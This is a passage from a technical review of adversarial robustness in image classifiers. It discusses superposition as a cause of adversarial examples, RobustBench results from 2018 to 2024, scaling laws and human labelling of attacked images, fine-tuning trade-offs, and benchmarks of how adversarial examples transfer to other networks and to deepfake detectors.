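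In all of this evidence, a pattern counts as useful if it helps predict a label. A pattern that separates cats from deer in CIFAR-10 might be a real property of the animals, or it might reflect how people took or compressed the photographs. The mislabelling experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because their test images come from the same collections as the training images or from similar ones. They also don't show that the patterns would help a model that learns without labels, for instance by filling in missing parts of images. If the patterns didn't help such a model, they would be better described as shortcuts for classification than as general knowledge about images.

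### Features that share directions

A competing explanation is that fragility comes from how a network stores features rather than which features it uses. Here a feature means a direction in a layer's activations, not any function of the image. A layer with 500 units has only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but a network may need to represent thousands of features. It can do so by using directions that are not quite at right angles, which is called superposition.

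The cost of superposition is interference. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and strength $a_i$, and the directions have length 1, a later layer that reads feature $j$ from the activations $h$ obtains

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \, (v_j^\top v_i).$$

On an ordinary image most features are absent, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many features at once, each with the sign that pushes $v_j^\top h$ in the desired direction. Suppose that 100 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.05 in absolute value, and the attacker changes each of their strengths by 0.05. Together these changes shift $v_j^\top h$ by 0.25, five times the effect of changing $a_j$ alone by 0.05. With random signs, the shift would typically be about 0.025.

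Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that interference may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features than it has units, which is called superposition, when each feature is rarely present, so they could control superposition by changing how often the features appeared. They then allowed perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's length and measured how much the reconstruction error grew.

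Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. The correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99 when the attack was calculated directly from the weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that vulnerability rises more than threefold as superposition forms. However, vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs.

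Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition in the toy networks. The robust networks stored fewer features, and in one comparison the ordinary network had twice as much interference as the robust one. Many of the robust networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter as well as their number.

These networks reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied a toy classifier. Each input contains several numbers for each class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer units than there are classes. Because the rule for the correct class is exact, the researchers could check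 that a perturbation had changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

With as many units as classes, the network gave each class its own direction, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested. When classes were added without adding units, robust accuracy fell steadily. Superposition was therefore enough to cause adversarial examples in this task.

Stevinson and colleagues also derived the best perturbation from the network's weights and found that PGD came close to it, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is limited evidence for superposition. Because the network is linear, the best perturbation is given by the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD should follow that gradient whether or not features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also cautions that an attack formula alone doesn't establish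 superposition as the source of vulnerability.

Their transfer experiment is more informative. They trained networks from different random starting parameters on three kinds of input and compared 45 pairs of networks for each kind.

| How the inputs for different classes occur together | Arrangement of class directions | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | differs between networks | 5% |
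| In pairs | partly fixed | 33% |
| In a fixed circular order | nearly the same, up to rotation | 98% |

Rotating all the directions together doesn't change their overlaps, so the same perturbation still works best. Networks that learn the same task therefore share adversarial examples when they arrange their classes in the same way, but mostly don't otherwise. Like the account of Ilyas and colleagues, this one attributes transfer to the data, but to which features occur together rather than which ones predict the label.

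### Superposition in image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a realistic network, so they compared ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different adversarial budgets. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders because nobody can count the features in such a network directly. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and is trained to rebuild each activation from only a few of them, which should be harder when more features share the layer. Reconstruction error fell as robustness increased.

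Adversarial examples also activated more of these directions. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number from 126 to 351, while the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128.

These results fit both the superposition account and Ilyas and colleagues' account. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store, so superposition falls. The experiment varied robustness and measured superposition, so it can't show that superposition made the ordinary network fragile.

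Stevinson and colleagues varied the pressure towards superposition in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They did this by inserting a narrow layer just before the class scores and changing its width. The weights after this layer can be used to predict how an attack changes the scores of other classes. For example, an attack that makes the model classify a truck as a car might be predicted to lower the score for "horse" and raise the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 when the layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten.

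With only two units, some of this agreement is built in, because the ten scores can change in only two independent ways. The correlation also describes the pattern of a successful attack, not how small a perturbation can succeed. The narrowest transformers were poor classifiers, with a clean accuracy of 58.7%, against 89.3% with ten units. At ten units, where the network is accurate and has as many units as classes, interference between the class directions explains little about the attack.

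Superposition can still arise without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased the weight decay in training transformers with 384 units, the number of dimensions the activations mainly used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. In many ordinary networks, the layer before the final scores also has fewer units than there are classes. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet, for example, has 512 units there and 1,000 classes.

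The evidence on transfer between these transformers is indirect. Transformers trained from different random starting parameters developed similar overlaps between classes, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10, and the directions for similar classes, such as cats and dogs, were close together. That similarity would help adversarial examples transfer, but the jump from 5% to 98% comes from the toy classifier. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and that it may matter most in networks with little spare capacity.

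## 2019 to 2026: how far data and scale have reduced the accuracy cost

In 2019, there seemed to be a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, at the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, the best-known TRADES model was more robust than the network of Mądry and colleagues but less accurate on clean images. By 2024, researchers had raised both together, to 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, mostly by training larger networks on far more images.

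### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Before 2020, most papers measured robust accuracy with their own version of PGD, and a badly chosen step size could make a weak model look robust. Croce and Hein designed the four attacks in AutoAttack so that nobody has to tune them:

1. A form of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and continues from the best point found so far.
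2. The same search with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.
3. A search for the shortest perturbation that, like DeepFool, treats the decision boundary as flat around the current image.
4. A random search, called Square Attack, that changes square patches of the image and uses the model's scores but not its gradient.

The loss in the second attack guards against gradients that vanish because the scores are large. If $z_{(1)}$ is the highest score and $z_{(3)}$ the third highest, its basic form is

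$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

If the correct class scores 6 and the next two classes score 5 and 1, the loss is −1/5, or −0.2. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.2. The loss turns positive when the model misclassifies the image.

RobustBench, the public ranking that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues started in 2020, runs AutoAttack on published models at fixed norms and budgets. Attacks designed for one defence can be stronger, but they take a lot of time and nobody can standardize them. RobustBench therefore accepts only models that have usable gradients, always give the same answer for the same input, and don't run an optimization loop while classifying. These conditions exclude the main ways of hiding a gradient that Athalye and colleagues found.

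AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced for each model. One model with a component based on differential equations had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% when the attacker added examples transferred from the network the model was built on. A similar correction changed the top of the ranking. Designers add the MeanSparse operator to a trained robust network to flatten small variations of its activations around their mean. It seemed to raise the leading network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. When attackers computed the gradient with a smooth substitute for the operator, as Athalye and colleagues had done with other defences, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly lower than without the operator.

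### The best scores by year

The table shows the most robust CIFAR-10 model that RobustBench lists for each year in which the record rose. All figures are for an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and each robust accuracy is the lowest known for that model. In the network names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a basic design.

| Year | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
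|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

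Robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points in six years, and clean accuracy rose at every step. More than half of the robust gain came in the first year. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The record may have stopped rising, or researchers may have stopped submitting models.

### More images, real and generated

Carmon and colleagues achieved the 2019 jump in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They used an ordinary network to label extra unlabeled photographs, then added these to the robust training. Their network had fewer layers than the TRADES model but was 4.8 points more accurate on clean images and 6.5 points more robust.

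Those two models also differed in other details of their training. Gowal and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in 2020 by training the same network with and without additional photographs. Later work replaced the photographs with generated images. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues used a million of them, and Gowal's group used 100 million. In 2023, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, by Zekai Wang and colleagues, used 50 million from a better diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. RobustBench doesn't count generated images as extra data.

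All the models in this table are WideResNet-70-16 networks for CIFAR-10, at the same L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Training images in addition to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Photographs (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a better generator (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

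Additional photographs raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7. The generated images of 2021 gave about as much robustness as photographs, but clean accuracy was over two points lower. The generator's quality seems to have mattered more than the number of images, since the 2023 network used half as many images as Gowal's group did and had higher clean and robust accuracy. The training methods also changed, so the whole difference in the table can't be attributed to the images.

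These results fit theories in which robust training needs more examples than ordinary training. They are also evidence against assuming that CIFAR-10 behaves exactly like the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, where more data cannot remove the tradeoff between standard and robust accuracy. If it did, and the networks of 2018 had already reached the limit, later networks could not have improved both accuracies at once.

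### Larger networks and a scaling law

Larger networks improved robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. With 100 million generated images, Gowal's group reached 58.50% robust accuracy with an 18-layer residual network, 63.38% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% with a WideResNet-70-16. Clean accuracy rose from 87.35% with the smallest network to 88.74% with the largest.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this could continue. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. For perfect images, two of their three formulas for the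 loss take the form

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. In one formula, lower image quality raises both $B$ and $E$, so an endless supply of mediocre images leaves a higher final loss.

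The formula also gives the best balance between the number of parameters, $N$, and the number of images, $D$, for a given amount of computation, which grows in proportion to $N \times D$. With good images, the best $N$ grows as the 0.48th power of computation and the best $D$ as the 0.52nd power. With 100 times the computation, the best choice is therefore a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as many images. With the poorest images, a simpler fit gave powers of 0.73 and 0.27, or a network about 29 times as large but only about 3.5 times as many images.

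By this standard, the record network of early 2023 was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%, while clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 93.11%. With more computation, they trained the network that still leads the CIFAR-10 ranking.

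The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching the estimated human level, also about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations in training, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors available in 2024. That is almost a billion times the computation used to train the study's best network, a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

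The predicted 90% ceiling is much less certain than the recommended network sizes. The formula predicted the losses for two held-out image generators well, and networks sized according to it set records. But the ceiling depends on extrapolating the formula over nine orders of magnitude and then converting a predicted loss into an accuracy. All the networks were also WideResNets trained with TRADES. A better design or training method could change $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $E$, and therefore both the ceiling and the compute needed to reach it.

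### Images that no longer show their original class

If no network can exceed 90% accuracy, the test may be flawed. Under AutoAttack, the best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can classify images, then tried to label the attacked versions. The three team members later labelled the clean versions too.

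The participants' accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. They labelled about 64% of the 2,629 difficult images correctly. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the difficult images correctly, which gives 85.31% overall under the same assumption.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, so the attack had in effect changed the object into a different one. The other invalid images no longer showed any clear object.

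The benchmark still marks an answer as correct only if it matches the original label. A classifier that matched human perception exactly would therefore get the 727 invalid images wrong, apart from lucky guesses, and could score at most about 92.7%. A score of 100% isn't a sensible target on these images, because it would require answers such as "horse" for pictures in which people no longer see a horse.

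Most of the network's 26.3% error rate comes from images that remained recognizable, which account for 19.0 points. Invalid images account for the other 7.3 points. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images, the network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%.

The human estimate is rough because it comes from only three people on one research team. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions of the images, which are only 32 pixels across, so about a third of the errors behind the 90.46% figure might have occurred without any attack. The attack was aimed at a network rather than at people, so the figure does not measure human robustness. Its agreement with the 90% ceiling from the scaling law could be partly a coincidence.

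The invalid images also weaken Yang and colleagues' argument that CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart to allow a perfect robust classifier. Their study measured only the distances between images in the data set. In the human test, changing some test images by 8/255 produced pictures that were not in the data set and that people assigned to another class.

### The remaining gap to ordinary models

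The remaining loss of clean accuracy depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. The leading robust network is only 1.1 points less accurate than this model on clean images, but it is 5.8 points less accurate than the best published ordinary model, which Bunzel found reaches 99.50%.

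The table lists the leading robust models as of 2026, according to the two sources. For CIFAR-10 in the L-infinity norm and for CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the robust accuracy is the lowest that any known attack has produced. The other two robust accuracies are AutoAttack results.

| Data set, norm and budget | Leading robust model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy |
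|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The score of 62.12% for Swin-L, a large vision transformer, may be too high, because stronger attacks lowered the scores of MeanSparse models by two to three points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The L2 score may be too high for the same reason.

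Neither comparison for CIFAR-10 isolates the accuracy lost to robust training. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 is much smaller than the leading robust network and was trained without generated images, so comparing the two understates the loss. Comparing the robust network with the best ordinary models overstates it, because many of those models have newer designs and were trained on enormous outside datasets.

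Bunzel therefore also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same design, where published figures existed. On CIFAR-10, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points in the L-infinity norm and 4.0 points in the L2 norm. The average gap was 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. These averages include old models as well as new ones. Bunzel found no published accuracy after ordinary training for the WideResNet-94-16 that leads on CIFAR-10, so how much accuracy that network loses to robustness is unknown. Measuring the loss would require training a copy on the same images without the attack.

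The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has shrunk, though its present size is less clear than the trend. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved from 87.54% to 91.00%. This reduced the gap from 25 points to less than 14. Measured the same way, the gap on CIFAR-10 shrank from 12.4 points to 8.1.

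### Moving along the trade-off and moving beyond it

For a given network and set of training images, the trade-off can be pictured as a curve showing the highest robust accuracy possible at each level of clean accuracy. Changing the weight in TRADES moves a model along its curve, raising one accuracy and lowering the other. A better method or more data can move the whole curve outward, raising both. The table shows RobustBench examples of both kinds of change, all on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

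| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training → TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% → 84.92% | 44.04% → 53.08% | mostly along |
| Robust WideResNet-70-16 → a robust network of that kind combined with an ordinary one | 93.25% → 95.19% | 70.69% → 69.71% | mostly along |
| CIFAR-10 images only → additional photographs, WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% → 91.10% | 57.14% → 65.87% | outward |
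| CIFAR-10 images only → 50 million generated, WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% → 93.25% | 57.14% → 70.69% | outward |

MixedNUTS, in the second row, combines the predictions of a robust network and a more accurate ordinary one. It gains about two points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy lost, which is a good trade if clean accuracy matters more.

Comparing two models doesn't always show whether the curve has moved. In the first row, TRADES lost 2.2 points of clean accuracy and gained 9.0 points of robust accuracy, which could be a move along the same curve or onto a slightly better one. The earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the curve did partly improve, because TRADES with a smaller weight beat standard adversarial training on both measures.

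### Treating training images differently

Adding images helps on average, but some may do harm. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network got them wrong during training. In adversarial training, the network began to fit the 10,000 hardest images only late in the run, after a scheduled cut in the size of its parameter updates. Its robust accuracy on test images began to fall quickly at the same point. Lee and colleagues concluded that the network was memorizing the labels of these hard images instead of learning anything that applied to new ones.

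In a logistic classifier, an image's influence on the parameters during training increases with the probability the classifier gives to the wrong class. If the score in favour of the correct class is 5, that probability is 0.7%, and an attack that lowers the score by 1 raises it only to 1.8%. If the score is 1, the same attack raises the probability from 27% to 50%. Training on attacked images therefore gives even more influence to images near the decision boundary, including unusual or mislabelled ones.

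Lee and colleagues' baseline had a clean accuracy of 87.19% and a robust accuracy of 51.80%. Robustness improved when they left out hard images, but they had no good way to decide how many to remove. Their method instead keeps every image and applies more label smoothing to the hard ones. Ordinary training sets a target probability of 1 for the labelled class, while label smoothing sets it slightly lower and divides the rest among the other classes. They report better robustness on several data sets and with several training algorithms.

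*Robust Alignment* starts from the related observation that weakening the attack on training images very near the boundary hardly affects robustness. Wang and colleagues weaken the attack on these images and also add a term to the loss. They make two altered copies of a training image, for instance by cropping it in two ways, and perturb both. They blend the perturbed copies and train the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the same blend of its predictions for the two unperturbed copies. They want the network's internal response to grow steadily with the perturbation, as long as the final answer stays the same. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, they report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than four standard methods and 14 more recent ones.

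The two papers agree that adversarial training shouldn't treat every image alike, but it is less clear how much their methods would add to the leading models. An improvement on a baseline with 51.80% robust accuracy may overlap with the gains already achieved by training on hundreds of millions of generated images.

### Fine-tuning large pre-trained networks

Many designers now use fine-tuning, which means adapting a network that someone else has trained on a large collection to their own task. In the 2025 conference paper *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues measured how fine-tuning on clean images affects robustness. They applied seven fine-tuning strategies to a vision transformer trained on 14 million images. They used five data sets to test adversarial robustness and a sixth to test accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as sketches.

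On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, four of the strategies reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10%. It also rose and then fell with the other strategies and data sets, peaking within the first three passes through the data. Clean and robust accuracy therefore improved together at first and conflicted only later. Li and colleagues suggest that the network learns fragile features of the new data as it fits that data more closely. Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture, by contrast, rose with clean accuracy.

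The best strategy depended on the task. Li and colleagues scored each one by the area under its curve of robust against clean accuracy. BitFit, which changes only the constants added within each layer, scored over 75% above the average of all the strategies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules into the network, scored 57.5% above average on Caltech-256 and 34.6% above on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. These are relative gains in area, not percentage points of accuracy. The attack was fairly weak, a 15-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 1/255, so the robust accuracies can't be compared with those on RobustBench.

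Adversarial fine-tuning trains a pretrained network on attacked images, but it needs a lot of memory when the network is large. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that 5% of a vision transformer's parameters received 67.7% of the gradient during this training. Setting those parameters to zero in the trained network cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.48%. Zeroing the high-gradient parameters also cut clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so they are important for ordinary classification too.

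This method updates only the parameters with the largest gradients. LoRA, the usual lightweight alternative, adds a small trainable correction to the existing weights. On CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the method's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was higher than LoRA's by 3.50 points for a small vision transformer and 3.35 points for a Swin-B. On a larger vision transformer, clean accuracy was 3.04 points higher and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 2.83 points higher. The method thus improves on LoRA's trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. It saves memory but not computation, and its robust accuracy remains far below that of the leading WideResNets.

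### Other norms and budgets

A robust accuracy figure applies only to the norm and budget used in the test. On CIFAR-10, for example, neither the set of perturbations allowed by an L2 budget of 0.5 nor the set allowed by an L-infinity budget of 8/255 contains the other. The L2 budget lets an attacker change a single pixel value by 0.5, about 16 times what the L-infinity budget allows. The L-infinity budget allows an L2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

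Complete robustness at one of these budgets guarantees little at the other. A model that withstands every L-infinity change of up to 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand L2 changes only up to 0.031, because a larger L2 change concentrated in one value would exceed the L-infinity limit. A model that withstands every L2 change of up to 0.5 is guaranteed to withstand L-infinity changes only up to $0.5/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 2.3/255.

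In practice, robustness carries over between norms better than these guarantees imply, but it still drops sharply when the test uses a different norm from training. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, describe this as a second trade-off, since training that improves L-infinity robustness typically reduces L2 robustness. They train three copies of a network separately, one on clean images and one on perturbed images for each norm. They regularly average the copies' parameters and restart each copy from the average. They report that the averaged network balances clean accuracy and robustness under both norms better than earlier methods.

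The human ceiling also depends on the attacker's budget. A smaller budget leaves less room to make an image look like a different object, so fewer attacked images would be invalid and a fair target would be closer to 100%. With a budget well above 8/255, even a classifier that agreed with people on every image would score below 92.7%.

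## 2020 to 2026: transfer tested again, on newer models and on people

By 2026, researchers had published more than a hundred attacks designed to make adversarial examples transfer, and a paper introducing a new attack usually reported that it beat older ones. Two large re-evaluations found that some of those comparisons were unfair. Other experiments tested transfer to detectors of faked faces, ballot readers, commercial vision-language models and human viewers, which the early studies had not covered.

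### Unfair comparisons between attacks

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) tested 23 attacks against 11 defences, including Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. It compared similar attacks under fair settings, which earlier papers had seldom done, and found that an early attack called DI beat all the later attacks of its kind. DI randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on the exact position of each pixel.

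An attack's transfer rate depends on its settings, including the number of steps, their size, and any older technique it builds on. If a new attack runs with better settings than the attacks it is compared with, part of its higher rate comes from those settings rather than the new idea.

The earlier papers had also used too few measures to compare how visible the perturbations were. If one attack moves every pixel value by 16 grey levels and another moves only a tenth of the values by 16, both perturbations have the same L-infinity norm, but the first is about three times as long in the L2 norm. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* found that attacks under the same L-infinity limit differed greatly in visibility, both by numerical measures and in a study with human viewers. A higher transfer rate may therefore come from a more visible perturbation. Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in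 *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, had already tried to correct for this by clipping every attack to a common L-infinity limit and reporting structural similarity to the clean image.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) benchmarks attacks within six categories under common settings. Wang and colleagues made the examples on a ResNet-50 from 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps for untargeted attacks. They then tested the examples on seven other ordinary networks and five defences. The table gives the percentage of examples that each model misclassified, for seven of the attacks that change how the gradient is computed or used. The last column averages the 12 targets.

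| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer (ViT) | Adversarially trained model | Mean of 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 40.0 | 28.7 |
| Repeated steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 21.7 |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 | 33.1 |
| VA-I-FGSM | 99.4 | 53.2 | 9.6 | 40.3 | 26.7 |
| AI-FGTM | 99.7 | 52.9 | 13.2 | 40.5 | 31.0 |
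| RAP | 99.9 | 87.8 | 23.8 | 42.9 | 49.8 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 84.6 | 46.3 | 49.7 | 65.4 |

Repeated gradient steps fooled the source model almost every time but transferred less often than a single step. Momentum corrects this by carrying earlier gradients forward. At each step, the attack follows the sign of

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1},$$

where $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier direction it keeps. A direction that raises the loss at only one point along the way then has little influence.

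VA-I-FGSM and AI-FGTM are newer than the momentum attack but transferred less well. VA-I-FGSM still looks like an improvement if it is compared only with plain repeated steps, a weak baseline, because it scores 26.7% against 21.7%.

The benchmark also has weaknesses. Its published averages include the source model, which makes repeated steps (27.7%) look nearly as good as a single step (30.3%). Its success rate counts every misclassified example, even if the target also misclassified the clean image. The adversarially trained model misclassified about 40% of the examples from five of the seven attacks, and most of those errors may be on images it gets wrong anyway. The perturbation budget is also four times the usual one for ImageNet, so the rates are weak evidence about transfer at 4/255.

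### Flat regions of the loss

RAP, one of the stronger attacks in the table, looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that keeps the source model's loss high even after the worst small additional change $n$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} L\big(f(x+\delta+n),\, y\big).$$

This favours places where the loss is high over a whole neighbourhood. Suppose the source model's loss rises to 5 on a peak 0.1 wide and to 4 on a plateau 1 wide, and the target model's loss has the same shape but is shifted by 0.3. An example at the middle of the source's peak misses the target's peak, but one at the middle of the source's plateau is still on the target's plateau. The slightly lower loss there may well be enough to cause an error.

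RAP fooled the 12 targets 49.8% of the time on average, compared with 21.7% for plain repeated steps. An attack that corrects each gradient with the average gradient from nearby points reached 48.8%, which also fits the idea that flatness helps transfer. Demontis and colleagues had found that strongly regularized models, whose losses are smoother, make better sources. But both attacks compute more gradients per step than the plain version, so the benchmark results don't show how much of the improvement comes from flatness and how much from extra computation.

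### Robust networks as source models

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, but it also seems to make the network a better source of adversarial examples that fool other networks. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 network designs for ImageNet. They used a variant that needs less computation because each gradient computation updates both the perturbation and the parameters.

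Testing every pair would have taken too long, so they chose four small designs as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They made untargeted examples from 2,000 images with a budget of 16/255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on those examples, so a lower figure means a more effective attack.

| Source model | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
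|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The targets are the same within each column, so its two figures are directly comparable. Switching from ordinary to adversarially trained sources lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by almost 35 percentage points and of ordinary targets by about six. Comparisons across a row are less reliable because adversarially trained networks usually misclassify more clean images, and the figures include those errors.

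The advantage held for both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and for attacks from one kind to the other. When the source and target were both adversarially trained convolutional networks, the target's accuracy fell to 9.02%. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern on CIFAR-10 in 2017, at half this perturbation budget. Their robust network lost far more accuracy to examples from another robust copy than to examples from an ordinary one.

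Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to learn similar robust features, and so to share weaknesses. If so, shared non-robust features can't be the only cause of transfer. A perturbation of 16 grey levels is large enough to alter the visible patterns that robust networks rely on. A perturbation limited to 4 grey levels could alter those patterns much less, and the advantage of robust sources might shrink.

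### Shared design, pretraining and training data

A deepfake detector decides whether a face image is authentic or has been generated or altered with AI. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated several influences that earlier comparisons had mixed together. They trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets with different kinds of manipulation. They then perturbed 2,000 manipulated images on each detector, with a budget of 8/255, and tested every detector on the examples from the other 59.

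The success rate counts only images that the target had correctly recognized as manipulated before the attack, so errors the target makes without an attack don't inflate the rate. To measure the effect of a shared design, the study compared pairs of detectors that shared a design with pairs that didn't. Within each pair, both detectors had the same pretraining and training data. The study measured the effects of the other properties in the same way.

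With a version of AutoAttack, the average success rate over all pairs was 7.21%. A shared network design had the largest effect, raising the rate by 22.34 percentage points. The second attack used a loss like Carlini and Wagner's, and its examples had to keep fooling the source model after small random rotations, shifts, resizing and added noise. Its average success rate was 19.52%. Shared pretraining raised it most, by 21.25 points, followed by shared training data, at 19.03 points.

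The best predictor of transfer therefore depends on the attack. An attack that still works after small changes to the image probably relies less on details of one network's design, so the data would matter more. The second attack was also designed to push examples past the source's decision threshold by a margin. The 2013 experiments had shown that examples that only just cross the source's boundary transfer badly.

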